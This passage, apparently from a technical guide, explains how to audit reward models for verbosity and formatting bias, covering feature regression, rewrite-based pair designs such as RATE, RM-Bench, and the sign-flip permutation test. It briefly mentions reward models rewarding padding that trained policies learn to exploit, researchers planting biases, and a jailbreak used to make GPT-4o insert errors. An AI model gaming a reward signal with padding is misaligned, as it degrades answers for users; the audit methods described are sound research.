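Longer answers tend to have more paragraphs, list items and bold text. If only one of these features affects a reward model's scores, the scores will still correlate with all of them.

Suppose that the differences in words and in list items have a correlation of 0.8 across a set of pairs. Let $r_W$ and $r_I$ be their correlations with the reward difference. A regression on both features estimates how the reward difference changes with one feature when the other stays fixed. With every variable scaled to have variance 1, the weight on words is

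$$\beta_W = \frac{r_W - 0.8\,r_I}{1 - 0.8^2}$$

and the weight on list items is the same expression with $r_W$ and $r_I$ swapped. The table applies these formulas to four imaginary reward models.

| Reward model | Correlation with words | Correlation with list items | Weight on words | Weight on list items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
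| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.72 | −0.28 |

A gives no weight to lists, C gives no weight to length, and D penalizes lists, yet all four models' scores correlate positively with both length and lists. D's scores correlate positively with lists only because answers with lists are usually longer.

Regression needs many response pairs to make these distinctions. With 100 pairs, the standard error of each weight for model B is about 0.15, so the 95% interval for its weight on list items runs from about −0.04 to 0.54. That range includes the true values for both A and C. With 1,000 pairs, the interval would shrink to about 0.16 to 0.34.

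Some measures of response length are so similar that separating them is pointless, and an auditor can usually keep one and drop the rest. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that the correlation with reward scores across a series of reward models ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 for word count and from 0.16 to 0.29 for character length.

Li and colleagues regressed people's votes on the normalised difference in length, together with headings, bold text and lists, and found that length had by far the largest effect. They caution that their analysis is observational. For example, explaining the reasoning behind an answer could make it both longer and better, and none of the features in their regression measure that. A regression can separate the effects of only the features it includes, so an audit also needs pairs of responses constructed to differ only in verbosity.

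### Feature lists in published studies

Wu's list has 13 features. Three measure size (words, characters and sentences) and three measure layout (line breaks, list items and code blocks). Four measure punctuation (the number of question marks, the number of exclamation marks, comma density and overall punctuation density). The other three are average word length, the share of distinct words and the share of capital letters. The list leaves out headings and bold text, which an audit of recent models would need. The paper names the features but gives no counting rules, so another team could not be sure of reproducing the list-item count.

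The features were a small part of a study of choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI responses and then had to justify some of their choices. In 200 cases Wu showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. Wu then trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogues with some of the labels reversed, and computed the 13 features for 17,104 test responses. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Wu attributes the increase to greater reliance on surface cues, which fits the idea that length affects a reward model's scores more when the signal from content is weak.

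Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, use only five features but define each one:

- the number of characters
- the number of double line breaks
- the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the prompt
- the number of exclamation marks
- the number of `**` markers.

The paper counts two markers for each bold span and counts the gaps between paragraphs. It defines response length in characters but reports that the average fell from 1,538 to 1,511 "tokens".

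The method, CIRM, uses these counts to find the neurons (individual units in the network) whose activity rises or falls most consistently with each feature across 500 benchmark examples. When the reward model scores new responses, CIRM sets each of these neurons to its median activity, so it no longer responds to the feature. This requires no retraining and affects fewer than 2% of the neurons.

CIRM had small effects on the reward models. For the two-billion-parameter GRM, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while accuracy on Easy ones fell from 86.7% to 86.2%. For the larger FsfairX, Hard accuracy fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. A simple length penalty of 0.001 points per character, which would lower the padded cactus answer's score by 0.238 points more than the short one's, raised Hard accuracy to 51.3% for GRM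 and 59.6% for FsfairX. It also lowered their Easy accuracy to 84.0% and 82.4%. CIRM did less harm on Easy comparisons but removed less of the bias.

CIRM also made both models slightly less accurate on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraph breaks, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest the corrections for different features may interfere with each other. They also acknowledge it is unclear how well the method works on biases other than the five they chose.

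### Letting a language model propose features

People can add to a hand-written list of features as they notice new habits. For example, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emojis and sentiment to Li and colleagues' features. But someone has to think of each feature first. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose the features.

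The search starts with sampled responses to prompts on one topic, along with the reward model's scores. A language model suggests features that seem more common in the high-scoring responses. Another rewrites responses to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses between them. The search keeps features that raise the reward but lead the judge to choose the version without them, generates variations on those features, and repeats the process over five rounds. The researchers then test the remaining features on new prompts with three different rewriting models.

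The search found 17 candidate biases in Skywork-V2-8B, which led the reward model benchmark RewardBench 2 at the time. The candidates came from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge after a correction for testing many features.

The strangest candidate was triple spaces between words, which came up for questions about politics. One sampled response contained a typo, so the language model first suggested spelling errors, which lowered the reward by 0.40 on average. It then suggested repeated words, which lowered the reward by 0.76, and extra spaces between words, which raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The reward model also scored triple-spaced responses higher on many other conversational topics, though not all.

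Redundant spacing is easy to overlook when listing features to check. Putting three spaces between words would lengthen the short cactus answer from 62 to 86 characters without changing its counts of words, sentences, paragraphs or list items, so an auditor who counted only words would miss the difference.

The search can also miss features. To test this, the researchers added a known bias to a reward model's scores, such as a bonus for lists, and checked whether the language model suggested that feature. It often did, even when they added a lot of random noise. It did best when many of the sampled responses had the feature and many did not, and it cannot find a feature that none of them has. Each condition had only ten trials, so the success rates are rough.

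The search is also poorly suited to finding a preference for length itself. The default instructions require the rewriting model to keep the response's approximate length, and they discourage features that would need major changes. A later system, *RewardExplainer* (2026), did find "redundant elaboration" among six candidate biases in another reward model, using explanations of 50 response pairs. Automated search therefore works best as a supplement to a fixed list, which is cheaper and easier to repeat.

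Structural counts are also useful for checking the pairs that a search produces. In one of Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's examples, the original response is "I can't help with that." The rewritten version adds a sentence recommending a mental health professional, which increases the length from 5 words to 18 despite the instruction to keep it similar. If the reward model scores the new version higher, the reason may be the recommendation or just the added length.

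## Building pairs that isolate verbosity

An audit compares a verbose response with a more concise one. If the two also differ in accuracy, tone or spelling, any of these may explain a difference in score, so what the auditor can conclude depends on how they build the pairs.

| Design | How to make a pair | What else may differ | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pair | Take two independently written responses | Almost anything | Association |
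| Natural pair matched on quality | Keep only pairs with equal ratings | Whatever the ratings miss | Association, with fewer rival explanations |
| Rewritten pair | Pad, expand or trim one response | Traces of the rewriting, added or lost content | Effect |
| Correct answer in two lengths | Write a short and a long solution with the same right result | Amount of explanation | Effect with correctness held fixed |
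| Style crossed with correctness | Write a right and a wrong answer in several styles | Content lost in the short style | Bias, with correctness as the standard |

Any design that shows an effect can also support a claim of bias if the auditor adds a standard, such as human judgements of the same pairs.

### Natural pairs

Natural pairs are easy to find because preference datasets are full of them. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured length and formatting in several such datasets. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. In a benchmark judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239 words, and 43% of the preferred answers contained bold text, against 17% of the others. These figures show only an association, because stronger language models may write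 longer answers with more bold text.

Matching pairs on an overall quality rating can bias the comparison. Suppose that raters judge content but also add half a point for every 100 extra words. If two answers have equal ratings and one is 200 words longer, the longer one's content must be a full point worse. A reward model that scored content alone would then score the shorter answer higher and look biased against length. Matching on a narrower judgement, such as factual correctness, is safer. This is possible with HelpSteer, one of the datasets that Reber and colleagues used, because people rated its responses separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Even then, the long and short answers may differ in ways that nobody rated.

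### What a single rewrite changes

Pairing a response with a rewrite of it keeps the topic and most of the content the same. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, for example, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) had a large Llama model add unnecessary length to test responses, then measured how much less often their reward models ranked each pair correctly. This measures how much padding harms ranking accuracy. To measure the size of a verbosity preference, an auditor should compare the padded response directly with its concise version.

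Language models rarely change only what they are told to change. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a reward model called ArmoRM gave 0.117 to a short forum answer about video games written without capital letters. GPT-4o then made the answer longer, and the score rose to 0.155, but GPT-4o had also tidied up the writing. When it shortened the answer again, the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the gain remained without the extra length.

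The sign-flip test randomly flips the signs of reward differences, which assumes that swapping the labels "verbose" and "concise" within a pair would not change the distribution of the data. This condition, called exchangeability, is threatened if every verbose response has been through a rewriter and every concise one is an original, because the verbose responses have then also been tidied. A reward model that rewards tidy writing and ignores length would score them higher on average, and the test would indicate a verbosity preference that doesn't exist. Using more pairs makes this worse, because the false result tends to become more statistically significant.

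### RATE: rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues designed RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, to remove the rewriter's influence. For length, it works as follows:

1. Label each original response as long or short.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to the opposite length and change nothing else.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result back to the original length.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the short one's score from the long one's. The original's score is not used.
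5. Average these differences over all the responses.

A little algebra shows why this can work. Let $V$ be 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and let $\xi$ stand for everything the rewriter might change by accident, such as spelling. Suppose the score is a sum $g(V) + h(\xi)$. For a short original with incidental features $\xi_0$, the first rewrite has features $\xi_1$ and the second has $\xi_2$. The two ways of computing the difference give

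$$\text{one rewrite: } g(1) - g(0) + h(\xi_1) - h(\xi_0)$$

$$\text{two rewrites: } g(1) - g(0) + h(\xi_1) - h(\xi_2)$$

The result includes the value of the tidying when only one rewrite is used, but with two rewrites the last two terms cancel on average if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a feature that should not affect the score, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to remove the opening vowel, it also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly gives zero. Over the whole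 set, as they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero and RATE's stayed near it.

The paper also reports ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen forum answers that GPT-4o rewrote to change their length. The last two columns below, calculated from those scores, show the long version's score minus the short version's.

| Original | Original's score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Difference, one rewrite | Difference, two rewrites |
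|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.117 | 0.155 | 0.147 | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| Short | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.163 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Short | 0.079 | 0.095 | 0.104 | 0.017 | −0.009 |
| Short | 0.106 | 0.128 | 0.121 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Long | 0.140 | 0.133 | 0.125 | 0.008 | −0.007 |
| Long | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Long | 0.137 | 0.113 | 0.110 | 0.024 | −0.003 |
| Long | 0.135 | 0.134 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

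With one rewrite, the long version scores higher in all eight comparisons, by an average of 0.019. A test that treats each comparison as a fair coin toss under the null hypothesis gives a p-value of 0.008. With two rewrites, the long version scores higher in five of eight, by an average of 0.002, and the p-value is 0.73. Eight answers are too few to conclude much about ArmoRM, but they show that the number of rewrites can greatly change the result.

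Half of these originals were long and half were short, but the errors of a single rewrite didn't cancel between the two halves. They would have cancelled if tidying had changed every answer's score by the same amount, because it would have favoured the long version in half the pairs and the short version in the other half. Instead, rewriting answers to the other length and back raised the short originals' scores by 0.025 on average and lowered the long originals' scores by 0.009. A likely reason is that shortening an answer removes details that lengthening it again doesn't restore.

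This is also a problem for RATE. Its proof assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score independently of the feature under test. Both assumptions hold fairly well when the feature is whether an answer opens with a vowel, but probably not when it is length, since a model told to lengthen an answer tends to add facts and a model told to shorten one tends to drop them. RATE removes the effect of tidier spelling but not of extra information, so it estimates the effect of whatever the rewriter does when asked for a longer answer. Also, one version in each pair has been rewritten once and the other twice. Starting from equal numbers of long and short originals at least ensures that the twice-rewritten version isn't always the longer one or always the shorter one.

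For several leading reward models of 2024, naive comparisons of long and short responses showed much larger length effects than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Their warning about natural pairs is fair, but their suggestion is harder to reconcile with the finding that policies became far wordier when researchers trained them on scores from such models.

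### "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog"

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the double rewrite to newer models and added human judgements. They studied five features, using 100 queries for each: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and vagueness. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, those for sycophancy were generated to express an opinion, and those for vagueness concerned research on language technology. GPT-4o answered each query, amplified the feature in its answer, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. For length, the instructions were to make the answer longer, or shorter, and change nothing else.

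Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, scored the two rewrites. Three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also judged them, and the standard was the majority of three human votes. For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the model preferred the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. The paper defines

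$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the model chose the amplified version, and miscalibration is how often it disagreed with the human majority.

Averaged over all five features, miscalibration was 39.4%, and the correlation between a feature and preference was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so the model tended to favour features that people mildly disliked. The features differ a lot, however. In a sample of the training data, when only one of the two answers had the feature, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time but the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, people's preference for structure was stronger than in the training data, their preference for jargon was weaker, and their preference for length was about the same.

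The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. After the researchers excluded ties and split votes, 89 pairs remained, so a 95% interval around 60.1% runs from about 50% to 70%. The reward models' preference for length is therefore barely distinguishable from no preference. There is stronger evidence for the 26-point gap between the models and people.

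The human labels used as the standard are also unreliable. The paper reports 71.9% agreement on length, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so the vote was unanimous on about 14 of the 89 pairs (16%). Three people choosing between two answers at random would be unanimous 25% of the time, or somewhat less if they could also call a tie, as these annotators could. On vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves, more than half the votes were unanimous. Some of the miscalibration on length must therefore come from noise in the human labels.

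Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on new pairs in which the losing answer was always a rejected answer rewritten to amplify the feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of vagueness (down 22.7 points) and jargon (down 17.0). For length, skew fell by 15.2 points (95% interval from 0.7 to 29.7), but miscalibration fell by only 3.4 (95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0). If all the changed verdicts went from the longer answer to the shorter, about three in five moved towards the human majority and the rest moved away. The retrained models favoured longer answers less often, but there is little sign that they had learned when people prefer a longer answer. Training them on length, jargon and vagueness together gave a similar result, with a length skew of 45.2%.

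### Changing only the formatting

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because an auditor can remove it without rewriting any sentences. A short program can delete the asterisks around bold text without adding traces of a language model's style. For each of several kinds of formatting, Zhang and colleagues collected 200 responses that used it and removed only that formatting. The table shows how often four of their models preferred the original, with ties counted as half.

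| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% |

A single "formatting bias" score would hide most of the differences between models and between types of formatting. ArmoRM almost always scored bold text higher, but lists made no difference to its scores. FsfairX scored responses with emojis lower. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, favored lists more strongly than FsfairX did.

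Zhang and colleagues also planted biases. They trained a reward model on data from which they had removed every response with a list, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the list version won, equal to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. An auditor can plant a bias in the same way to check a set of test pairs, since pairs that fail to reveal a planted bias are unlikely to reveal a natural one.

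### RM-Bench: crossing style with correctness

Rewritten pairs show whether style affects the score, but not whether it outweighs substance. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made it wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

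The benchmark repeats this comparison for about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both a right and a wrong answer. In chat, the researchers used a jailbreak to make it insert factual errors, and people checked both answers. In code and mathematics, they sampled many answers and sorted them with automatic tests. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown from each answer to make a plain version, and summarised that to make a concise one. Pairing each of the three styles of the right answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

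| Style of the right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three splits. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall in 2024, was right in 89.0% of Easy comparisons, 74.7% of Normal ones and 46.6% of Hard ones. In Hard comparisons on mathematics, it was right only 28.4% of the time. SOLAR-10.7B did worse on Easy (57.5%) than on Hard (69.4%), so it favoured the plainer answers.

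The gap between Easy and Hard is good evidence of bias if correctness is the standard, but it doesn't isolate verbosity, because two of the three Hard comparisons involve Markdown. Only the comparison between a concise right answer and a detailed plain-text wrong one changes length without changing formatting, so an auditor interested in length should report it separately. The difference in length also varies by subject. In chat, the right answers average 40 tokens in the concise style and 351 in the detailed one, so the concise version must leave out a lot of content. In code, the averages are 503 and 628. The wrong answers in chat are also about 15% longer than the right ones in both detailed styles, so even some Normal comparisons slightly favor a model that scores shorter answers higher.

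The same material can be used to measure the effect of verbosity by scoring concise and detailed versions of the same correct answer. Short and long correct solutions to problems with known answers, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, also hold correctness fixed. If the longer solution scores higher, the correctness of the result can't explain the difference, but the working it shows might.

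### Choosing a standard for bias

The human majority is the natural standard if the reward model is meant to predict what people prefer, but that majority depends on which pairs are judged and who judges them. In Chatbot Arena's natural pairs, the preferred answers were longer on average. When Bharadwaj and colleagues took queries from the same site and had a model lengthen the answers, paid raters preferred the shorter version about two thirds of the time. Different people voted, but the simplest explanation is that people like the content that longer answers often contain and dislike padding. An auditor should therefore collect human judgements on the same pairs that the reward model scores, with enough votes per pair to identify the majority preference despite disagreement.

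Correctness is a firmer standard because it doesn't depend on taste. It is the right one for a reward model that will train a policy on mathematics or code, where choosing a well-presented wrong answer is a mistake. But it can't rank two answers that are both correct, as they usually are in ordinary conversation.

A third possible standard is the user's stated wish for brevity. If the prompt asks for one sentence, a reward model that scores a padded paragraph above a good one-sentence answer is wrong, and no survey is needed to show this. An auditor can score the same pair with and without the request in the prompt, and compare the reward difference between the long and short answers in each case. If the difference falls sharply when the user asks for brevity, the model is responding to the request. If it hardly changes, the model probably rewards length regardless. This standard covers only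 prompts where the user has said what length they want, and a preference for length elsewhere may still be reasonable.

For a general assistant, the best main standard is probably the response that most human raters prefer in each rewritten pair, with correctness and requests for brevity as checks.

### Checks before scoring

The auditor should check every pair before seeing any scores, since it is tempting afterwards to find fault with the inconvenient ones.

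The two versions should make the same claims. A person or a language model can list the claims in each version and discard pairs whose claims differ. This check matters most for length, because it is impossible to lengthen an answer and change nothing else. Reading a sample of the pairs also catches unexpected failures. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite responses that were phrased as questions, it often answered the questions instead, until they told it not to.

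Both versions must fit within the reward model's input limit. Suppose the limit is 512 tokens and the prompt and markup take up 80. A concise answer of 200 tokens fits, but a padded answer of 480 loses its last 48, so the reward model would score an answer that stops mid-sentence. A low score caused by the cutoff could look like a penalty for length. In one experiment, Reber and colleagues dropped reviews whose original or rewritten text exceeded 512 tokens. Dropping the whole pair is the right remedy, but it removes the longest responses, so auditors should report how many pairs they lost and limit their conclusions to shorter responses.

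Both versions also need the same chat template, including the marker that ends the response. Rewriters sometimes add an introduction such as "Here is the longer version:", which the auditor should delete. It also helps to include control pairs in which the rewriter is told to rephrase a response at the same length. If the rephrased versions score higher than the originals, the rewriter's style is raising the scores, and the auditor should not trust pairs in which only one version has been rewritten.

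## The sign-flip test, step by step

After the reward model scores both responses in every pair, the auditor calculates the difference in reward for each pair. The auditor then uses the sign-flip test to find how often chance alone would produce a mean difference at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

### The null hypothesis

The null hypothesis is that the labels "verbose" and "concise" are exchangeable within each pair. If $S_v$ and $S_c$ are the scores of the verbose and concise responses, then $(S_v, S_c)$ has the same distribution as $(S_c, S_v)$. It follows that the reward difference

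$$D = S_v - S_c$$

has the same distribution as $-D$. If the verbose response scores 3.1 and the concise one 1.9, the difference is 1.2. Swapping the labels would leave both scores alone and turn the difference into −1.2, and under the null hypothesis the two results are equally likely.

The test keeps the sizes of the differences fixed and treats only their signs as random. If the null hypothesis is true and the pairs are independent, each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all $2^n$ sign patterns for $n$ pairs are equally likely. The mean differences under these patterns form the reference distribution, which contains the means the same pairs could have produced if the labels had no bearing on the scores. The p-value is the share of these means at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

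This null hypothesis requires the differences to be symmetric around zero, which is a little stronger than requiring their mean to be zero. The test can give misleading results if the differences are skewed or the pairs are related.

### Eight pairs, worked in full

Suppose that eight pairs give these reward differences:

1.2, 0.8, 0.5, −0.3, 0.9, 0.4, −0.1, 0.6

The eight differences add up to 4.0, so their mean is 0.5. Every sign pattern has eight differences, so comparing totals gives the same answer as comparing means.

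There is no need to write out all 256 patterns. If every difference were positive, the total would be 4.8, and making one negative lowers the total by twice its size. In the observed pattern, 0.3 and 0.1 are negative, which lowers the total by 0.8. Another pattern reaches 4.0 or more only if the sizes of its negative differences add up to at most 0.4. Five patterns qualify:

| Negative differences | Sum of their sizes | Total | Mean |
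|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.8 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.575 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 0.525 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 (observed) | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.500 |

Reversing every sign in these patterns gives five more, with totals of −4.0 or below. Ten of the 256 patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is 10/256, or 0.039. The auditor would reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level. The one-sided p-value is 5/256, or 0.020, but an auditor should use it only if they decided before seeing any scores to ignore a preference for concise responses.

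The last pattern in the table ties with the observed one, so it counts toward the p-value, which covers all results at least as extreme as the observed result. A program can miss the tie because computers store most decimal fractions, including 0.1 and 0.3, only approximately, and the error in a sum depends on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding the differences in the order listed above gives exactly 4 for both patterns. Adding them from largest to smallest in absolute value gives 4.000000000000001 for the observed pattern and 4 for the tied one. The program then leaves out the tied pattern and its mirror image, and reports a p-value of 8/256, or 0.031. A small tolerance in the comparison prevents this, as does converting the scores to whole numbers (here, tenths of a point).

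### The algorithm

With few pairs, a program can try every pattern:

    exact_test(d):
        n = length of d
        observed = |mean of d|
        count = 0
        for each of the 2^n lists s of n signs (+1 or -1):
            if |mean of s[i] * d[i]| >= observed - 1e-9:
                count = count + 1
        return count / 2^n

Each extra pair doubles the work. Twenty pairs have about a million patterns, which is still manageable, but fifty have about $10^{15}$. For larger audits, the program draws $B$ patterns at random:

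    random_test(d, B):
        observed = |mean of d|
        c = 0
        repeat B times:
            draw each s[i] as +1 or -1 with equal probability
            if |mean of s[i] * d[i]| >= observed - 1e-9:
                c = c + 1
        return (c + 1) / (B + 1)

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python package that compares two language models on the same questions and can run this test for the auditor. The package tries every sign pattern for up to 12 items and draws patterns at random for more. For a verbosity audit, the auditor can substitute the verbose responses' scores for the first model's results and the concise responses' scores for the second's.

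### Why the formula adds one

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that dividing $c$ by $B$ produces too many false positives, even though $c/B$ is the share of random patterns that were at least as extreme.

Under the null hypothesis, the observed pattern is itself a random draw from the equally likely patterns. Together with the $B$ drawn by the program, this makes $B+1$ patterns, and the observed one is equally likely to take any rank among them. If there are no ties, the probability that $c$ or fewer of the others are at least as extreme is

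$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}$$

Suppose the auditor draws 100 patterns and rejects the null hypothesis whenever $c/B$ is at most 0.05, meaning $c$ is 5 or less. The false positive rate is then 6/101, or 5.9%. With only 20 draws, it rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. Under the corrected formula with 100 draws, the auditor rejects only when $c$ is 4 or less, so the rate is 5/101, just under 5%.

The uncorrected formula can also give a p-value of zero, which is impossible in the full test because it counts the observed pattern, which is always as extreme as itself. The problem grows with the number of tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations per gene. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them because zero is below any threshold.

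The added one is consistent with the definition of a p-value as a probability under the null hypothesis, because the observed result belongs among the random ones if that hypothesis is true. Some statisticians still object to it. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) describes an argument by Pesarin and Salmaso that the observed result does not belong there if there is a real effect, because the observed mean then comes from a different distribution. Brainder considers the formula the best choice for practical work.

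The proof also depends on which patterns the program can draw. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, consider Phipson and Smyth's proof incomplete because it omits the necessary condition that the possible rearrangements form a group. For sign flips, this means that applying two patterns in a row must give another pattern in the set, every pattern must have an inverse in the set, and the set must include the pattern that leaves all the signs alone. The full set of $2^n$ patterns meets these conditions. A program that always flips exactly half the signs, perhaps to keep the patterns balanced, violates them, and its test can be invalid. Hemerik and Goeman also show that with the added one, the false positive rate stays at or below the chosen level whether or not the program can draw the same pattern twice.

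Allowing repeats makes the formula slightly too cautious, because the observed pattern may be drawn again. Phipson and Smyth's permp function, in the R package statmod, corrects for this. The correction matters only when the number of draws is a sizeable share of the number of possible patterns, and then it is usually simpler to test every pattern.

### How precise the p-value can be

Auditors often choose $B = 9{,}999$ because the denominator is then a round 10,000. The random p-value has a standard error of about

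$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}}$$

where $p$ is the value from trying every pattern. For the eight pairs, that is 0.0019, so about 95% of runs with 9,999 draws would give a p-value between 0.035 and 0.043. If the full p-value were exactly 0.05, most runs would fall between 0.046 and 0.054, and the verdict at the 5% level would depend on the random seed. An auditor who gets a result so close to the threshold should draw more patterns. The auditor should also fix the seed in advance, so that there is no temptation to try several.

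Drawing more random sign flips cannot make up for having too few pairs. With $n$ pairs, there are $2^n$ ways to assign the signs. The two that give every difference the same sign are always at least as extreme as the observed result, so the two-sided p-value cannot be smaller than $2/2^n$.

| Pairs | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
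| 8 | 256 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0020 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.000061 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0000019 |

With 9,999 random draws there is also a floor of 0.0001, however many pairs there are.

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes the sign-flip test for small improvements in machine learning but applies it to three paired training runs at a time, which is too few because of the first limit. In one comparison, a text classifier improved by an average of 1.03 percentage points. An ordinary t-test that ignored the pairing gave a p-value of 0.003, while the sign-flip test gave 0.24. Du presents the lack of significant results as useful caution, but with three pairs the full test cannot give a p-value below 0.25, so no improvement could have been significant. The reported 0.24 is below that minimum because of random sampling error, and trying all eight sign patterns would have been quicker.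 Du suggests five or more runs for moderate effects, but five is still too few at the 5% level.

### Fisher, Pitman and Darwin's maize

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the test in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), using data from an experiment by Charles Darwin. Darwin had grown 15 pairs of maize plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised, to see which kind grew taller. The cross-fertilised plant was taller in 13 pairs, and the mean difference was 2.6 inches. Fisher found that 863 of the 32,768 possible sign patterns had a total at least as large as the observed one, including 28 exact ties. Doubling that proportion to include the other tail gives a two-sided p-value of 0.053.

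Fisher's justification for flipping the signs depends on tossing a coin for each pair to decide which plant gets which spot in the pot. One spot may get more light or better soil, but the toss makes that advantage equally likely to raise or lower the difference between the plants. A single toss for the whole experiment would put all the cross-fertilised plants on the same side of their pots. If that were the west side, a draught from the east might favour every one of them, and the experimenter would wrongly credit the result to cross-fertilisation. Fisher called the lack of randomisation the one flaw in Darwin's procedure, but there may have been another. Jacquez and Jacquez (2002), in *Fisher's randomization test and Darwin's data*, conclude from Darwin's own description that the plants were not true pairs, although they consider Fisher's test sound.

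If every verbose response in an audit is a rewrite, the audit can't separate the effect of verbosity from the effect of rewriting, just as planting all the cross-fertilised maize on one side would mix the effect of fertilisation with that of position. Auditors can follow Fisher and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to pad a concise original or trim a verbose one. This only partly solves the problem, because padding and trimming can have different side effects, as they seemed to in the ArmoRM scores from Reber and colleagues.

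In 1937 E. J. G. Pitman began a series of papers on tests that need no assumption about the shape of the population, and some textbooks call the sign-flip test the Fisher-Pitman test. His *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference* explains why the signs can be flipped. If the null hypothesis is true, cross-fertilisation affects a plant's growth no more than a label tied to it would, so swapping the labels in a pair only reverses the sign of the difference. The shortcut of adding up the negative differences also comes from these notes.

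Pitman calls this form of the test "closed" because it uses only the observed pairs and makes no assumption about a population they came from. In an audit, a small p-value is therefore evidence about the pairs tested. Extending the conclusion to other prompts requires a further argument, for example that the tested prompts are a random sample of those the policy will receive.

Fisher meant the test as a check on the simpler t-test, not a replacement for it. He said so in later editions, where he also complained about extravagant claims for tests of this kind. One of his objections was that enumerating the patterns by hand was tedious, but a computer now does it in a fraction of a second. He also argued that experimenters usually know a good deal about how their measurements behave, and that they lose something by discarding this knowledge. That argument is weaker for reward differences, which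 have no long record of following a normal distribution.

### Other paired tests on the same data

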